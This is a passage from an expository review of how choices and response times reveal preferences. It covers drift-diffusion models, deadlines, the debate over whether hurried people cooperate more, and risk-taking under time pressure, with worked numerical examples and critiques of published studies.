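The trial-to-trial variation in drift also seems to have risen, from 0.129 to 0.218, though with less statistical support (p = 0.09). Milosavljevic and colleagues suggest that students who spent less time on a snack measured its value less accurately. If so, an observer who corrected only for the lower boundary would still underestimate how much the students cared.

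The fitted values don't explain why the student became more accurate under pressure. This person had a lower boundary, a lower drift and more variable drift in the hurried session, all of which should have reduced accuracy. Perhaps the ratings were unreliable in one session. The model fits the group averages well, but an observer usually wants to know about one person.

### Deadlines are different from a request to hurry

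A person asked to be quick can lower her boundary once and leave it there, but if her train leaves in ten seconds, she should keep lowering it. In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, Frazier and Yu worked out the best policy for someone who must decide which of two sources is producing a series of observations. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, a small amount for each unit of time, and at least 0.5, the average penalty for guessing, for missing the deadline. The person may be unsure when the deadline will come, either because it varies or because her sense of time is imprecise.

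At each step she compares what she expects to lose by answering now with what she expects to lose by waiting for one more observation. Waiting is worthwhile only if she is unsure enough that the observation might change her answer. As the deadline approaches, waiting also carries a growing risk of running out of time, so she should wait only if her belief is closer to 50:50. The range of beliefs at which she should continue therefore shrinks. With a fixed deadline, the two boundaries of this range meet before time runs out, and she gives whichever answer looks better. If she is less certain about the deadline, she should narrow the range earlier. Frazier and Yu predict that people with a poor sense of time will answer sooner and less accurately.

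The result requires that the chance that the deadline is about to arrive, given that it hasn't arrived yet, never falls as time passes. A fixed deadline meets this condition, as do normal, gamma and uniform distributions. A deadline that can come only very early or very late doesn't, because someone who has got past the early moment knows she is safe for a while and may sensibly become more careful again. Frazier and Yu also state that the boundaries eventually meet whenever the deadline is certain to come at some point. Their proof assumes that the chance of the deadline arriving at the next step, if it hasn't arrived yet, approaches one, which is false when that chance is the same at every step. Her situation then doesn't change as she waits, so the best boundaries stay constant, as they do when there is no deadline.

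If the boundary falls over time, a slow choice is less likely to be right than a fast one with the same drift. The log-odds that a choice made at time *t* is the better one are 2*v* times the boundary's height at *t*. With a drift of 0.5, the woman is right 88% of the time if she decides while the boundary is at 2, and 69% if she decides after it has fallen to 0.8. The observer therefore needs a different β for early and late choices. The ratio of average choice to average time also no longer equals *v*/*a*, because *a* changes over time.

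The snack experiment had no deadline, so it is unsurprising that moving boundaries did not improve the full model. The experiment provides little evidence about how people choose under a deadline.

### Preferences without assumptions about the noise

Everything so far depends on the drift-diffusion model being right. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) asked how much an observer can learn from choices and response times under much weaker assumptions. In their framework, the woman's utility for tea minus her utility for coffee, *V*, varies randomly from morning to morning, and she buys tea when *V* is positive. Her underlying preference is the average of *V*, and the observer wants to know whether that average is above or below zero.

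An observer cannot tell from choices alone whether *V* is positive on average. He can learn from the share of tea choices how often *V* is positive, but not how large it is. Observers usually assume that *V* is distributed symmetrically around its average, as the Boltzmann model does. In a working-paper version, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) give an example where this assumption leads to the opposite of the right answer. A person repeatedly chooses between 1 for certain and a 5% chance of 20. Her tolerance for risk varies, and she takes the gamble 40% of the time. An observer who assumes symmetry concludes that she prefers the certain payment, but the gamble is better for her on average by 0.05 units of utility. It is worse by at most 0.83 units when she dislikes it, and can be better by as much as 2.31 when she likes it.

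Response times can reveal this kind of asymmetry. The theorem assumes that a choice is faster when the momentary difference in utility is larger, whichever option is ahead, but the observer does not have to know how much faster. Quick purchases of tea then come from mornings when *V* was large and positive, and quick purchases of coffee from mornings when it was large and negative.

Let *p* be the share of tea, and let *F*(*t*) be the proportion of purchases of a given drink that she makes within time *t*. The observer can conclude that she likes tea at least as much as coffee if

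$$(1-p)\,F_{\text{coffee}}(t) \;\le\; p\,F_{\text{tea}}(t) \quad \text{for every } t$$

The left side is the share of all mornings on which she has bought coffee by time *t*, and the right side is the share on which she has bought tea by then. The condition therefore requires that, as the observer counts purchases from quickest to slowest, the tea count never falls below the coffee count. If the tea count also exceeds the coffee count at some point, she strictly prefers tea.

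The proof is short. Choices made within time *t* are those in which *V* was at least a certain size *s*, in one direction or the other. If tea is never behind in the count, then *V* is above *s* at least as often as it is below −*s*, for every *s*. The average of *V* can be written as

$$E[V] = \int_0^\infty \big[\,P(V>s) - P(V<-s)\,\big]\,ds$$

and every term inside the integral is zero or more, so the average is too.

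Suppose the woman buys tea on 60 mornings and coffee on 40. If she bought tea 15 times and coffee 8 times within the first second, and tea stays ahead in the running count, the observer can conclude that she prefers tea. If she instead bought coffee 20 times and tea 10 times within the first second, the theorem doesn't apply, because coffee leads the count early even though tea leads at the end. Perhaps she mildly prefers tea on most mornings but strongly prefers coffee on the rest, and the observer cannot tell which drink she values more on average without knowing how speed translates into utility.

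The theorem also supports no conclusion about the gamble. If larger differences in utility produce faster choices, the quickest 20% of choices all favour the gamble, because the difference exceeds 0.83 only when the gamble is ahead. But across all choices, the certain payment is chosen more often, by 60 to 40, so the observer avoids the wrong conclusion without reaching the right one.

The condition for inferring a preference may rarely fail if the usual models are roughly correct. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that it holds in data from any symmetric model in which response time falls as the utility difference grows, and in data from drift-diffusion models with constant or falling boundaries. In the simple drift-diffusion model, both choices have the same distribution of response times, so the drink she buys more often overall also leads among the choices made within any given time. Response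 times in that model therefore add no information about which drink she prefers, but they do help measure how strongly she prefers it.

The assumption about speed is fragile. If coffee is at the front of the counter, she can buy it faster however much she likes it. Habit causes a worse problem. Suppose that on 60 mornings she buys her usual coffee within a second, without thinking, and on the other 40 she stops to think and buys tea. Coffee is ahead at every point in the count, so the theorem implies that she prefers coffee, which may be wrong. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulsive tendencies complicate the relation between speed and correctness, and it is in these cases that an observer of hurried people most needs help.

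If the observer assumes symmetry, he can use response times to rank two drinks that she has never chosen between. Suppose she picks tea over coffee 70% of the time and tea over juice 80% of the time. For each pair, he finds the response time within which she made a fraction (1 − *p*)/*p* of her tea choices, where *p* is the share of choices in which she picked tea. This is the 43rd percentile for coffee and the 25th for juice. If the time for coffee is longer, she prefers coffee to juice.

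These percentiles come from the symmetry. Let *m* be the average advantage of tea. *V* falls below zero, and she buys the other drink, exactly as often as *V* rises above 2*m*. Her quickest tea purchases happen on the mornings when *V* is above 2*m*, which are a share 1 − *p* of all mornings. The slowest of these purchases therefore takes as long as she needs when tea is ahead by exactly 2*m*. A longer time means a smaller *m*, so the other drink is closer to tea in her preferences. Average response times would not work, because they mix mornings when tea was barely ahead with mornings when it was far ahead.

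### Estimating the strength of preferences from times

The theorem ranks options but does not measure how much a person cares about price, taste or delay. For that, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, return to the ratio of average choice to average time. They choose a formula *g* that predicts the ratio from the features of the two options, and adjust its parameters to minimise

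$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{t_i}{2}\,g_i^2 - z_i\,g_i\right)$$

over *n* recorded choices. Here *t*ᵢ is the time that choice *i* took and *z*ᵢ is 1 or −1. For one pair of options seen many times, the average of this expression is *E*[*T*]*g*²/2 − *E*[*z*]*g*. Its derivative is zero when *g* equals *E*[*z*]/*E*[*T*], which in the drift-diffusion model is *v*/*a*. The observer therefore never has to see the same pair twice, as long as his formula is flexible enough to produce the right ratio for every pair. He also doesn't need to ask people to rate the options first, as Milosavljevic and colleagues did.

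If utility is a weighted sum of features, the expression is quadratic in the weights, so a computer can minimise it easily. Echenique and colleagues prove that the expected squared error in the estimated drift then shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Without response times, the model reduces to standard logit regression, which estimates the weights multiplied by *a*. The new method estimates the weights divided by *a*, so combining the two gives both the weights and the boundary, as multiplying the log-odds by the ratio did for the woman at the kiosk.

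If the starting point varies randomly from trial to trial, the usual approach of maximum likelihood becomes intractable, but the ratio still equals *v*/*a* as long as the average starting point is zero. This follows from the first equation above, because a random start adds its own average to the final total. A start that leans towards one option would break the equality.

The snack data suggest two more ways the method could fail. One is latency, the time a person spends seeing the options and moving a hand. The method's version of the drift-diffusion model leaves this out and treats the response time as the moment when evidence reaches a boundary. Suppose the woman in the table above needs one extra unit of time to reach for her purse. An observer who does not subtract it will infer a drift of 0.43 on quiet mornings and 0.31 on rushed ones, and will again conclude that her preference weakens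 when she is in a hurry. Latency matters most for fast choices because it makes up most of their response time.

The other is variation in drift, which seemed to increase when the students hurried. If her drift is 0.9 on half of all mornings and 0.1 on the rest, the average is still 0.5. But she takes longer to choose on the low-drift mornings, so they have more weight in the ratio. With a boundary of 2, the observer would estimate a drift of about 0.38.

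Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, link time to utility more loosely. They had 30 people compare mobile phone contracts. They assume that response times follow a standard distribution, such as the exponential, that depends on the difference in utility, and that the choice and the time are independent once the utilities are known. This independence holds in the simple drift-diffusion model, but not for a person whose errors are unusually slow or fast.

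### Ten dollars later or less money now

In an experiment by Amasino and colleagues, 100 people each made about 141 choices between some amount of money immediately and ten dollars after a delay. Echenique and colleagues applied their method to these choices, assuming that each dollar raises utility by a fixed amount and each unit of delay lowers it by a fixed amount. For each person, they estimated these two amounts from the first 100 choices and used them to predict the remaining 40 or so.

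| Model | Choices predicted wrongly |
|---|---|
| Drift-diffusion, choices and times | 6.27% |
| Drift-diffusion, choices only (logit) | 7.54% |
| Log-normal race, choices and times | 12.15% |

In the race model, each option accumulates evidence separately, and the first to finish is chosen. Using response times reduced the logit model's errors by about a sixth, or half a choice out of 40 for a typical person. The improvement is modest because the choices alone already predicted well.

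The model also predicted response times. Echenique and colleagues drew an interval of one standard deviation on either side of each predicted mean, and about 95% of the observed times fell inside. They regard this as accurate, but it suggests that the intervals are too wide. If the drift-diffusion model were right, such an interval should contain only about 80% of the times for closely matched options, and fewer when one option is clearly better.

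The two weights also imply a discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it is delayed by one unit of time. A higher factor means more patience. Using response times raised the estimate for almost 90% of the participants. Echenique and colleagues conclude that the standard method, which uses only choices, slightly underestimates people's patience. They trust the new estimates more because those estimates predict better.

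This conclusion has a problem. The discount factor depends only on the ratio of the two weights, and the boundary cancels out of that ratio. If the drift-diffusion model were correct, estimates with and without response times should approach the same factor as the data grow. With 100 choices per person they would differ by chance, but the differences should not go in the same direction for nine people in ten. Either one of the methods is biased in samples of this size, or the model misdescribes how these people decide. If the model is wrong, better predictions would not guarantee a better estimate of patience.

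## Sharing money under time pressure

In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people share more money when they have to decide quickly. They used a public goods game, in which four strangers each receive 40 units of money and choose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally, so each player receives half a unit for every unit anyone contributes. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 80 units instead of 40. But whatever the others do, a player earns 20 more by contributing nothing than by contributing everything. Some participants had to decide within ten seconds, and others had to wait at least ten seconds.

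Even if hurried people do give more, their generosity isn't necessarily innate, because a quick response can be learned. Many readers nevertheless took the result as a discovery about human nature, and Bushwick, in *Human First Impulse Is Generosity*, reported for Scientific American that it indicates generosity is innate. Rand and his colleagues later proposed that people get used to cooperating in daily life, where they meet the same people again and others can punish selfishness. On this account, people bring the habit into a single game with strangers and drop it if they have time to notice that they would earn more by being selfish. A hurried gift would then come from something like the default distribution in the timed puzzles.

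### The replication in 21 laboratories

*Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) combined 21 new runs of the experiment, all registered in advance. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more people contributed under time pressure than after a forced delay.

| Participants included | Original experiment | 21 replications |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.6 | −0.37 |
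| Only those who kept to the time limits | 15.31 | 10.37 |

The effect appears only when the analysis leaves out people who broke the time rules. In the replications, 65.9% of the time-pressure group missed the deadline, while 7.5% of the delay group answered too early. Leaving these people out removes far more of one group than the other, so the two groups are no longer comparable.

People who decide quickly may also tend to give more. If so, the one-third of the time-pressure group who met the deadline would give more on average than the delay group, which includes both quick and slow people, even if the deadline changed nobody's contribution. The replication figures imply that people who met the deadline gave about 16 points more than people who missed it, which is enough to produce the whole 10-point effect. Bouwmeester and colleagues concluded that the results fit selection bias and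 no causal effect of time pressure.

Including everyone also has a drawback, because if most participants ignore the deadline, their unhurried choices dilute any effect on the rest. Rand has argued that this explains many of the failures to find an effect. In *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited*, Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues (2020) compared experiments and did not find that the effect was reliably larger where more people complied. They also note that Tinghög and colleagues found no effect in 2013, despite largely solving the compliance problem.

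Kvarven and colleagues pooled 82 experiments with 29,315 participants. Some used deadlines, while others discouraged deliberation in other ways, such as giving people a second task at the same time. On average, these methods raised contributions by 2.19 percentage points. Rand's 2016 meta-analysis, *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, had put the effect at about 6 points. Even the smaller figure depended on six experiments with instructions to rely on emotion rather than reason, which participants may have understood as a request to be kind. The estimate for time pressure alone was 0.62 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If the true effect were 1 point, a single experiment would need about 50,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

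The results are similar when people give money away rather than contribute to a common pot. *Altruism, fast and slow?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens, 2020) found no overall effect of intuition on giving. The newest meta-analysis, *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* (Capraro, 2024), covers honesty, reciprocity and moral rules as well as giving and cooperation. Capraro concludes that intuition favours self-preservation: people avoid being harmed, avoid harming others, and dislike ending up with less than others, which is quite different from having an innate impulse to give.

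These null results may be due more to the ten-second deadlines than to haste having no effect. An earlier review, *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (Capraro, 2019), noted that participants can think for as long as they like on the instruction screen before the clock starts, and that ten seconds may be too long to capture a first impulse. By comparison, the students who chose between snacks needed about half a second to decide.

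### Two hundred choices with a two-second limit

An average effect near zero could also occur if time pressure makes some people more generous and others more selfish. *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* (Chen and Krajbich, 2018) tested this possibility with 102 people in Ohio and Konstanz, who each made 200 choices about dividing money with an anonymous partner. In one choice, a participant could take 95 units and leave 18 for her partner, or take 85 and leave 21. The generous option always cost the participant between 2 and 10 units and gave the partner between 3 and 57 more.

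Participants made 50 of these choices within two seconds each and another 50 only after looking at the options for ten seconds. They could take as long as they liked over the other 100, half of which came at the start and half at the end.

Chen and Krajbich measured generosity with a formula in which a person's utility is her own payoff minus a weight *w* times the amount by which she is ahead:

$$U = \text{own} - w\,(\text{own} - \text{partner's})$$

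In the example above, the selfish option is worth 95 − 77*w* and the generous one 85 − 64*w*, so she should give only if *w* is more than 10/13, or about 0.77. When she can give her partner 57 units by giving up 2, a weight of just over 0.03 is enough. Because the amount she had to give up for each unit her partner gained varied so much, the researchers could estimate each person's weight from the point at which she stopped giving.

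They then compared each person's weight under the different time conditions. People who were generous with unlimited time became more generous when hurried (p = 0.024), and people who were selfish became more selfish (p = 0.041). After the forced delay, selfish people became less selfish (p = 0.004), and generous people became only slightly less generous, a change that could be due to chance (p = 0.167).

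The time-pressure result is more convincing than the p-values suggest. When researchers classify people by a noisy measurement, the same people tend to look less extreme on the next one. This regression to the mean should have moved both groups towards the middle, but under time pressure they moved away from it. Regression to the mean could, however, explain some or all of the change after a delay.

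A later preregistered study, *Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints*, similarly found that time pressure strengthened the link between generous choices and people's social value orientation, a standard measure of how much they care about what others receive. The effect was very small, with a correlation of about 0.02 when people simply divided money.

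### Evidence that starts nearer one boundary

The simple drift-diffusion model cannot explain why selfish and generous people's choices moved further apart under time pressure. In the model, time pressure brings the decision boundaries closer together. If evidence starts halfway between them, this moves everyone's choices towards 50:50, so the two groups should become more alike. Chen and Krajbich propose that each person's evidence starts nearer the boundary for the option they usually choose. This starting point affects choices more when there is less time to accumulate evidence.

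Suppose a person's evidence starts 60% of the way from the "generous" boundary to the "selfish" one, but the drift is 0.2 towards generous, so with unlimited time she would give. If the boundaries are 4 apart, she starts 2.4 from the generous one. Let *X* be her distance from that boundary. As in the snack model, an exponential of the evidence, here exp(0.4*X*), keeps the same average throughout. It starts at exp(0.96), or 2.61, and ends at exp(1.6), or 4.95, if she is selfish and at 1 if she is generous. With *P* for the probability of the selfish choice,

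$$4.95\,P + (1-P) = 2.61, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P = \frac{1.61}{3.95} \approx 0.41$$

If time pressure narrows the distance between the boundaries to 1.6 and she still starts 60% of the way across, the starting value is 1.47 and the value at the selfish boundary is 1.90. *P* is then 0.47/0.90, or 52%. The choice she makes more often has switched from generous to selfish, although she values both outcomes exactly as before.

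An observer who uses the Boltzmann model would conclude that she prefers the selfish option when hurried, whatever positive β he assumes.

In the next table, her values favour the selfish option instead. She starts 60% of the way towards it in every case.

| Distance between boundaries | Selfish choices, drift 0.2 towards generous | Selfish choices, drift 0.2 towards selfish |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 77% |
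| 1.6 | 52% | 67% |
| Almost 0 | 60% | 60% |

Under time pressure, the figures in both columns move towards 60%, much as puzzle solvers moved towards their default. A model with a default of choosing selfishly 60% of the time, and with β set to match these drifts and boundaries, gives nearly the same figures for the middle column, 40% and 52%. Without response times, an observer would need very many choices to tell the two models apart.

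In the right-hand column, haste makes her less selfish. By Chen and Krajbich's measure, she would still be more selfish overall, because the measure depends on the choices in which she is equally likely to be selfish or generous. She reaches that point at a drift towards generous of 0.10 when the boundaries are 4 apart and 0.26 when they are 1.6 apart, so her partner must gain more before she gives half the time when she is hurried.

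Chen and Krajbich tested the account by estimating each person's starting point from unhurried choices only, then checking whether it matched the direction of that person's shift under time pressure. On a scale where 0.5 is the middle and 1 is the selfish boundary, the group estimate was 0.547 for the 56 people who were more selfish under pressure than after a delay, and 0.403 for the 46 who were more generous under pressure. But for about three in ten individuals, the estimated starting point was exactly in the middle or on the side opposite to their shift.

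The starting point was less useful for predicting what people did with unlimited time. Chen and Krajbich fitted the model to half of the games without a time limit and predicted the share of selfish choices in each of the others. The average error was 6.3 percentage points for people who leaned towards selfishness under time pressure and 6.9 for those who leaned towards generosity, compared with 6.2 and 7.5 for a plain logistic regression on the payoffs. The main support for a biased start is that it explains the effect of time pressure, but Chen and Krajbich did not fit the model to the choices made under pressure, because the two-second limit distorts the response times.

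It is also unclear what the head start consists of. The amounts changed on every trial, so a person could not lean towards the selfish option until she had seen which one it was. Chen and Krajbich suggest that people look at their own payoffs first. If so, the head start may arise because people have not yet read all the payoffs. Someone who has seen only her own payoffs, 95 or 85, will take 95, even if she would have cared about her partner's share once she had read it.

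*Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice* (2020) develops this explanation. In its first experiment, 60 people chose generously 41% of the time when they took 3.7 seconds on average and 37% when they took 0.9 seconds, but the drop did not recur in two replications. If attention is the cause, the observer needs to know what the person looked at before she chose, and would be wrong to correct for a habit instead.

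### Why a fast choice need not be an intuitive one

Among participants who were free to take their time, those who answered quickly gave more, which Rand, Greene and Nowak took as further evidence that generosity is intuitive. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, warn against this kind of argument. People choose faster when they like one option much more than the other, so the speed of a choice depends on which options the researcher offers. People will choose ale quickly if an experimenter pairs fine ales with cheap bourbons, and bourbon quickly if the ales are cheap and the bourbons fine, so neither result shows which drink they favour by instinct.

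Krajbich and colleagues demonstrated this by having 175 people play the public goods game three times with no time limit. They changed how much each contributed unit returned to every group member. In the original game, each unit returned 0.5. The table gives contributions as a share of the money people received, for everyone and for the faster and slower halves.

| Return to each member | Everyone | Faster half | Slower half |
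|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

The faster half gave more than the slower half only in the game where giving was cheap. They gave much less in the game where it was expensive, and the difference in the original game was small enough to be due to chance. If speed revealed an instinct to give, the faster half should have given more in all three games.

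*Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation* is a meta-analysis with 5,232 participants. It found that prosocial people cooperated more when they answered quickly, while individualists cooperated more when they answered slowly, so each group was faster when choosing what it generally preferred.

Krajbich and colleagues note that their argument doesn't directly apply to experiments that impose a deadline, because the researcher decides who has to hurry. It does apply when researchers exclude people who missed the deadline. The people who remain are disproportionately those who found the choice easy, and whether most of them give money or keep it depends on the game.

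### Telling a habit from a preference

A person who takes the selfish option in two seconds may want the money or may just be in the habit of choosing that option. Changing the payoffs is one way to find out. A bias she has before seeing the amounts cannot depend on them, but a preference should respond when her partner stands to gain 57 units instead of 3. Chen and Krajbich found that even under the two-second limit, people chose faster when their estimated utilities for the two options were further apart, so the hurried choices were not purely habit.

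Response times provide another test if the observer compares choices in which the preference is equally strong. In such choices, a head start towards the selfish boundary still makes selfish choices faster than generous ones, while in the simple model a stronger drift alone does not. Krajbich and colleagues compared response times this way for 25 people dividing money without such a tight limit. Selfish choices were faster overall, at 2.8 seconds against 3.1, but the difference disappeared after the researchers accounted for strength of preference. This counts against a head start that everyone shares, though individual head starts in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

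Giving people more time is a less reliable test of preference here than it was for the puzzles. For the puzzles, the option a person chose more often with more time was the one she preferred. In the example above, that rule works as long as she starts 60% of the way across under every time limit. It can fail if the start instead stays a fixed distance from the middle, as it does in the simulations Chen and Krajbich used to illustrate their account.

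Suppose she starts 0.4 to the selfish side of the middle, with a drift of 0.2 towards the selfish choice. She makes that choice 81% of the time when the boundaries are 1.6 apart and 77% when they are 4 apart. An observer applying the rule would conclude from this drop that she prefers to give. The selfish share rises again only with much wider boundaries, reaching 86% when they are 8 apart.

Researchers can also ask the same person twice. In the seven studies in *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices*, participants first answered under time pressure while doing another mental task, then answered again with as much time as they wanted. If someone first gives money away but keeps it after reflection, her first answer was probably not a considered preference. If her two answers agree, researchers learn less, because her habit may match what she wants, or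 she may be sticking to what she said.

Habit and preference will often agree because preferences produce habits. Chen and Krajbich suggest that people who usually make the same choice move their starting point towards it to save time. They leave open whether this lean comes from earlier decisions, upbringing, genes or the instructions. A researcher could test the role of earlier decisions by randomly assigning some people to a long practice block in which the generous option also pays them more, then giving everyone the original choices again. If practice made people more generous under a two-second limit but not when they had plenty of time, the extra generosity would be a habit.

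## Risky choices under time pressure

When a person takes more gambles in a hurry, time pressure may have made her like risk more. She may also want the same things as before but be making more mistakes, or she may have switched to a simpler rule that happens to make her gamble more. A financial adviser would buy her riskier shares if he thought she had become bolder, but would give her more time if he thought she was making mistakes.

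Economists call a person risk-averse if she prefers a certain payment to a gamble with the same expected value (its average payout over many repetitions), such as €10 over a 50% chance of €20. Suppose she takes the gamble in 40% of such choices when she has plenty of time and in 45% when she is rushed. She may have become less risk-averse, or she may just be making more random errors, which move any share closer to 50% (Olschewski and Rieskamp, 2021, *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*).

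### How noise imitates a change in risk attitude

Researchers often measure risk aversion with a list of choices between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option improves from row to row, so a consistent person starts with the safe option and switches once. The more safe choices she makes, the more risk-averse she appears.

Suppose a list has ten rows, and a person who makes no errors would pick the safe option *n* times. If she instead answers at random in a fraction *e* of the rows, she picks the safe option in half of those, so her average number of safe choices is

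$$(1-e)\,n + \frac{10\,e}{2} \;=\; n + e\,(5-n)$$

With *e* at 40%, someone who would pick the safe option 3 times picks it 3.8 times on average, so she looks more risk-averse than she is. Someone who would pick it 7 times picks it 6.2 times on average, so she looks less risk-averse than she is.

The same person's choices can lead to both errors, depending on the list. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) used two such lists in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*. In the first, the safe option was a coin toss for 30 or 50 Danish crowns, and the risky one was a coin toss for 5 crowns or a prize that rose from 60 to 220. In the second, the safe option paid 25 or 45 crowns, and the large prize rose from 40 to 215. A mildly risk-averse person whose utility for an amount of money is that amount raised to the power 0.7 would make 3 safe choices in the first list and 7 in the second if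 she always followed her preferences. If time pressure makes her answer 40% of the rows at random, an observer using the first list will conclude that it makes her more cautious, and an observer using the second will conclude that it makes her less cautious.

Andersson and colleagues tested, without time pressure, whether less intelligent people are more risk-averse, as several earlier studies had reported, or only make more errors. They gave the lists and a reasoning test to a large sample of Danish adults. People with higher test scores made fewer safe choices in the first list (a correlation of −0.07) and more in the second (0.11). They found the same reversal among the 905 people who completed both lists, although intelligence cannot make someone both less and more averse to risk. When they analysed the lists together and let the amount of noise vary with the test score, the relation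 between intelligence and risk aversion disappeared.

The correlations are weak, and something other than random error could also explain them. A person who switches near the middle of any list, whatever the prizes, would also make too many safe choices in the first list and too few in the second.

### Gains and losses with four seconds to choose

Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2011), in *Tempus Fugit*, tested whether time pressure affects gains and losses differently. They divided 176 students in Amsterdam into groups with either four seconds or one minute for each choice. The students typically took a little over two seconds under the short limit and about six under the long one. If a student missed the limit on a choice that was later drawn for payment, they received the worst outcome in that choice.

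When students chose between a possible gain and its expected value, they took the certain amount 73.9% of the time with a minute to decide and 71.7% of the time with four seconds. With losses, such as a choice between losing €10 for certain and a 50% chance of losing €20, the shorter limit raised the share of certain choices from 46.7% to 60.1% (p = 0.007). When both options were uncertain losses with the same expected value, hurried students chose the less variable one about 14 percentage points more often. The 2013 published version of *Tempus fugit* reports the same contrast between gains and losses from two experiments.

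Kocher and colleagues concluded that hurried students were not simply choosing more randomly, because random errors would move a share towards 50%, while the share for losses went from just below 50% to well above it. This reasoning is sound for one person facing one choice, but random errors can move an average over many people across 50%. Suppose 70% of students mildly prefer the gamble and take the certain loss 27% of the time, while the other 30% strongly prefer the certain loss and take it 98% of the time. The average is 48%. If haste makes everyone's choices noisier by halving β, the two groups take the certain loss 38% and 88% of the time, and the average rises to 53%. This happens because noise affects weak preferences more than strong ones. To produce a rise of 13 points, the two groups would have to differ much more, so a real change in how the students treated losses remains the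 more likely explanation.

The noise explanation is stronger for choices that mixed gains and losses. In some of these, one gamble had only gains, while the other had a higher expected value but could result in a loss. For example, one gamble paid €2 or €7, and the other had an 80% chance of winning €7 and a 20% chance of losing €4. In other choices, one gamble had only losses, while the other had a lower expected value but some chance of a gain. Half of the students saw the expected values on screen.

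| Choice that lowers expected value | Expected values shown | With a minute | With four seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a possible loss | No | 47% | 59% |
| Avoiding a possible loss | Yes | 31% | 53% |
| Seeking a possible gain | No | 28% | 47% |
| Seeking a possible gain | Yes | 10% | 41% |

Kocher and colleagues noted that giving losses more weight would explain why hurried students avoided possible losses, but not why they also sought possible gains. They suggested that hurried people use a simpler strategy of attending to their chance of at least breaking even. But every share in the table starts below 50%, and the shares for seeking a gain only move closer to 50%, as they would if students made more random errors. They also found that students who avoided possible losses tended to be the ones who sought possible gains. Differences in how randomly students answered could explain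 this too, because those who answer more randomly will make both choices more often.

Some of the students became less consistent. Kocher and colleagues also gave each student a list of seven choices with an overall time limit, and dropped ten people who switched back and forth between the safe and risky options, nine of whom were under time pressure. They found no effect of time pressure on risk attitude in that list, but their analysis left out the people whose choices were most visibly noisy.

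### The same payoffs in different words

The same outcome can also be described as either a gain or a loss. In *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision-making*, Guo, Trueblood and Diederich (2016) told participants, for example, that they had received $78 and could either keep $20 for certain or take a gamble with a 26% chance of keeping the full amount and a 74% chance of losing it all. On other trials, the certain option read "Lose $58" instead of "Keep $20". The payoffs were the same, but people usually gamble more when the certain option is described as a loss, which psychologists call a framing effect.

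In the first experiment, 195 students made these choices with a one-second limit and with no limit. The money was imaginary, and the instructions in the hurried trials asked only for speed, so participants may also have cared less about the payoffs. In the second experiment, 13 people made choices for real money in four sessions, with the same overall goal in hurried and unhurried trials. The third experiment compared limits of one and three seconds. Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021) later repeated the experiment in *Time to Pay Attention?*, using a camera to record where people looked. The table gives the share of choices in which people took the gamble.

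| Experiment | "Keep", more time | "Keep", hurried | "Lose", more time | "Lose", hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, first (195 people) | 40% | 31% | 59% | 65% |
| Guo and colleagues, second (13 people) | 54% | 49% | 66% | 68% |
| Guo and colleagues, third (52 people) | 58% | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Roberts and colleagues (45 people) | 52% | 34% | 64% | 64% |

In the first experiment, time pressure moved both shares away from 50%, widening the gap between the two wordings from 19 points to 34. More random error should have narrowed the gap, and a general change in taste for risk would have moved both shares in the same direction. Instead, people under time pressure chose more cautiously in the "keep" trials and took more risks in the "lose" trials, so an observer who saw only one kind of trial would misjudge how haste affects risk-taking in general.

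The results for the "lose" wording also seem to conflict with those of Kocher and colleagues, whose hurried students gambled less with losses, but the tasks differed in many ways. Kocher's students chose between amounts they might actually have to give up, and had four seconds to read them, while Guo's participants saw a pie chart for each option and had about a second. In Guo's first two experiments, the wording changed only for the certain option, while in the third it changed for the gamble as well. Applying a rule such as "haste increases risk aversion for losses" therefore requires knowing how the choice looked on the screen.

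Guo and colleagues attribute the larger framing effect to a fast, emotional system that takes over when there is no time for careful thought. Roberts and colleagues offer an explanation that does not need such a system. In their experiment, hurried people made 54.4% of their choices after looking at only one option, compared with 11.7% when they had unlimited time. In those cases, they nearly always chose the option they had looked at. The certain option appeared as a circle in a single shade of grey, and people could tell from the shade, even out of the corner of their eye, whether it was a gain or a loss. When it was a gain, hurried people looked at it first 68% of the time, up from 58% without a time limit. When it was a loss, time pressure hardly affected where they looked first and did not affect how often they gambled.

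Hurried people were also less likely to look at the second option when the first one had a high expected value, unless the first was a certain loss. They seem to have taken the first satisfactory option they found, as Simon's chooser does. If so, their choices depended on the colours and layout of the screen as well as on how much they like risk. This explanation rests on a correlation, because Roberts and colleagues did not control where people looked. Some participants may have looked first at the option they were already inclined to choose.

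*Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?* provides further evidence against the emotional explanation. It compared choices that arouse strong feelings with choices that do not. If time pressure made people rely more on emotion, the difference in risk aversion between the two kinds of choice should have grown, but it shrank slightly.

### Separating preference, noise and strategy

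Olschewski and Rieskamp tested all three explanations on the same choices. Their main model gives each gamble *a* the utility

$$U(a) = \mathrm{EV}(a) + r\,\mathrm{SD}(a)$$

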